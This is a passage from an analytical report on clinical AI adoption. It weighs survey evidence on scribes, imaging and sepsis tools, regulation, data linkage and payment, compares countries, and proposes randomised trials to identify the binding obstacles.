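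The surveys agree that few respondents see resistance from clinicians or patients as the main problem. Only 17% of the health systems in Poon's survey put low use by clinicians among their top two obstacles, and 9% of the surgeons named patients' acceptance. Trust came tenth of the 12 obstacles that governments rated. But executives may underestimate the problem with clinicians. At the 26 English hospitals with stroke software, clinicians used it for only about half of stroke patients.

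### What health systems did

Poon and colleagues also asked which kinds of AI each health system had deployed and how successful each kind had been, so we can compare the executives' opinions with their organisations' behaviour. The first three rows of this table come from the survey, and the rest describe how each product usually reaches American hospitals.

| | Ambient scribes | Imaging AI | Sepsis prediction |
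|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed in at least some areas | 60% | 90% | 67% |
| Fully deployed | 14% | 40% | 48% |
| High success in the wider category | 53% (documentation) | 19% (diagnosis) | 38% (risk prediction) |
| Pooled patient records needed to build it? | Few | Yes | Yes |
| FDA authorisation? | Usually not needed | Needed | Most hospitals use models without it |
| Separate payment from insurers? | No | For a few products | No |
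| Change in clinicians' work | They check a draft instead of typing | They consider an extra finding | They respond to alerts, most of them false |

Ranking the uses by deployment gives the exact reverse of ranking them by success. Time on the market explains part of this. Imaging products have been on sale since the 2010s, and Poon and colleagues note that some risk models had been available at modest cost for more than five years. Scribes based on generative AI were much newer, yet less than two years after the release of ChatGPT they were the only use in the survey that every system was working on.

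The success figures are rough. Executives rated whole categories, so one who liked the hospital's X-ray software but was disappointed by its pathology software may have given diagnosis a low rating. Only five of the roughly 26 systems that rated diagnosis reported high success. With so few answers, the true share among similar systems could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 38%. The range for documentation is 38% to 67%, so the gap between diagnosis and documentation is probably real. The range for risk prediction, 24% to 55%, overlaps with both.

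It is also unclear what the executives meant by success. Most of the health systems (74%) always measured whether staff used their AI tools, but only 17% always measured the effect on health disparities. The executives gave their opinions of AI scribes before the randomised trials of 2025, which found modest time savings.

### Which explanations survive

Of the three kinds of AI, imaging AI has spread the furthest in American hospitals, even though it is the only one that normally has to go through the FDA. This suggests that authorisation is not the main obstacle. Companies built imaging and sepsis products despite needing patient records to do so, and hospitals bought all three kinds even though insurers seldom paid for them separately.

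But the table includes only products that developers managed to build, not those that never obtained records or authorisation. Generative devices are absent because the FDA had authorised none. The table also covers large health systems, which can pay for software from their general budgets more easily than a small rural hospital can. The comparison therefore weakens the case that data, authorisation or separate payment is the main obstacle to using conventional AI at large American health systems. It provides little evidence about new kinds of product or poorer hospitals.

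Sepsis prediction is also evidence against the idea that hospitals avoid products that disrupt clinicians' work. It requires the most from nurses and doctors, yet it was fully deployed in more health systems than either of the others. One explanation is that executives decide what to install, while clinicians decide whether to respond. Disruption may better explain why sepsis models disappoint than whether hospitals install them.

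Two explanations fit the rapid spread of scribes. One is that clinicians who use a scribe benefit directly, by the end of the same appointment. Reducing the burden on staff was among the top two goals for AI at 72% of the health systems in Poon's study, compared with 56% for patient safety and quality. The other is that language models became good enough for this work while health systems were worried about burnout after the pandemic. Both explanations predict rapid spread, so telling them apart requires evidence from other products.

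The same survey covers several that generally need no FDA authorisation:

| Use of AI | Who gains most directly | Deployed in at least some areas | Developing or piloting | No activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling patients' messages | Clinicians | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Medical coding for bills | The hospital | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Translation | Patients | 10% | 43% | 48% |
| Summaries of clinic patients' records | Clinicians | 7% | 74% | 19% |
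| Simplifying text for patients | Patients | 2% | 43% | 55% |

A product can be free from device rules and still not spread. Only one health system had deployed a tool that rewrites text so that patients can understand it, although this is one of the easier tasks for a language model and needs no archive of hospital records. Patients would gain most from such a tool and the hospital would earn little, which supports the explanation that products spread when clinicians or hospitals gain directly.

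A tool's direct benefit to clinicians seems to help adoption only once the tool works well enough to use. Record summaries would save doctors a lot of reading, but only three systems had deployed them in clinics, while 31 were still developing or piloting them. The tools may not have been reliable enough in 2024, and a summary that leaves out an allergy could do serious harm.

The systems were not always satisfied with AI that brought a financial return, either. Nearly half had deployed AI for medical coding, but only 23% of those working on AI for billing and payment reported high success with it.

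The executives' behaviour fits their complaint about immature tools fairly well, because most of them were using imaging and sepsis products they did not consider very successful. It fits their concern about regulation less well, since the most heavily regulated of the three main products was the most widely deployed. They may have been thinking of generative AI, for which the rules were less clear. Money seems to have influenced which products they chose more than whether they bought any. In McKinsey's later survey, 82% of leaders expected generative AI to pay for itself, though only 45% had quantified the return.

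Doctors have also kept adopting AI despite worries about liability. The share of US doctors who use it has reached 81% in the American Medical Association's surveys, according to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*.

### Do countries with better records use more AI?

If poorly linked records were the main obstacle, countries with well-linked records should use more AI in care. WHO/Europe cites Estonia, where one platform joins health records, insurance data and population databases and now supports AI tools. But one example does not show that other countries are held back by the lack of such a platform.

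The figures for the whole region don't settle the question either. Of the 50 governments, 33 had created a health data hub and 32 reported using AI to help with diagnosis. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 21 countries to have both (33 × 32 ÷ 50). A much larger overlap would suggest a connection, though it might only mean that rich countries can afford both.

The 32 countries counted as using AI include 15 with established uses, 14 with pilots and three with only informal use. Italy reported informal use in all seven of the survey's fields and no official applications, according to Euronews (2025). A government that keeps better track of its hospitals could also appear to use more AI than others when it doesn't.

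The same data are a rough test of whether strict regulation keeps AI out. NDTV's *WHO says AI use in health care gaining ground across EU* reports that 74% of EU countries (20 of 27) used AI-assisted diagnostics. That leaves 12 users among the other 23 countries, or 52%. The EU's device law has not put its members behind their neighbours. However, the WHO's European region extends to Central Asia, and many of its non-EU countries are poorer, so the EU's greater wealth could be hiding a harmful effect of regulation.

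Surveys of doctors do not depend on what governments know. From March to September 2025, the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, surveyed 10,895 primary care doctors in ten countries. *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork* (Zhang, 2026) reports that New Zealand had the highest share using AI in some way, at 55%, followed by Canada at 46%. If linked records were essential, Canada would be unlikely to rank second, because in 2022 only 36% of its family doctors could exchange patient information electronically. Sweden, which has kept national health registers for decades, ranked lower. AI scribes may explain much of this, since they need little information beyond the conversation in the room. The result might be different for AI that predicts illness from a patient's history.

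Poorly connected systems may matter more when a country tries to expand AI beyond a few hospitals. The OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that all the member countries interviewed used AI in their health systems, but only 10% of medical imaging applications were in use nationally. The OECD blames fragmented data, inconsistent policies and weak governance. England's experience partly supports this, because different IT systems delayed its chest X-ray programme. But England also got stroke software into every stroke centre without first unifying those systems, so fragmentation can slow a national programme without stopping it.

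### Studies that would give a better answer

Many studies ask people whether they intend to use AI and then look for characteristics that predict the answer. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi, 2026) did this with 119 health workers and students, and found that awareness and knowledge of AI were the strongest predictors. But people who already like AI may read more about it, so the result does not show that a training course would increase use. People who intend to use AI also may not do so on a busy ward.

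A randomised trial could remove one obstacle at a time. Suppose researchers offer the same product to four groups of hospitals and count how many use it routinely a year later. The results might look like this:

| | No help with installation | An engineer and a project manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays for the licence | 20% | 45% |
| Free licence | 25% | 75% |

In this example, help with installation raises use by 25 percentage points, while a free licence alone raises it by only five, so installation is the binding obstacle at first. Once hospitals have that help, a free licence adds another 30 points, and money becomes the binding obstacle. A survey that asked each hospital to name its main problem would miss this larger effect of a free licence after installation help.

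Researchers would need about 50 hospitals in each of four groups, or 200 in all, to reliably detect the difference between 20% and 45%. England has only 124 acute trusts, so the trial would need a larger country or several countries. The English government could still run a smaller trial as part of its plan to bring AI to every trust by 2029. It could give all the remaining trusts the software and a randomly chosen half of them a project manager as well. With around 60 trusts left, this trial could detect only a large effect, but choosing the trusts at random would cost almost nothing. The researchers should also track patients' health, because better installation could increase the use of a product that does no good.

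Canada could test how much price matters. Its digital health agency gave more than 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence for an AI scribe. The College of Family Physicians of Canada (CFPC) wants the federal government to keep covering the cost, which it puts at $100 million a year in *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* (2026). If most clinicians stop using their scribes when they have to pay, price was the deciding obstacle for them. The agency could also find out how large a subsidy they need by offering renewals at randomly chosen prices. Clinicians who turned down a free licence must have had some other reason, and researchers could ask them what it was.

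The European Health Data Space opens most kinds of records to researchers and developers in March 2029, but genetic data only in March 2031. This gap could help test whether access to records is the main obstacle. If it is, new products that use ordinary hospital records should become more common during those two years relative to products that depend on genetic data. The comparison would be imperfect, because developers will prepare in advance and the two kinds of product differ in other ways.

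None of these studies would count the products that nobody built. To count them, somebody would have to register AI projects when developers first request data, then record how far each project gets and why it stops. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, but public funders could make registration a condition of their grants.
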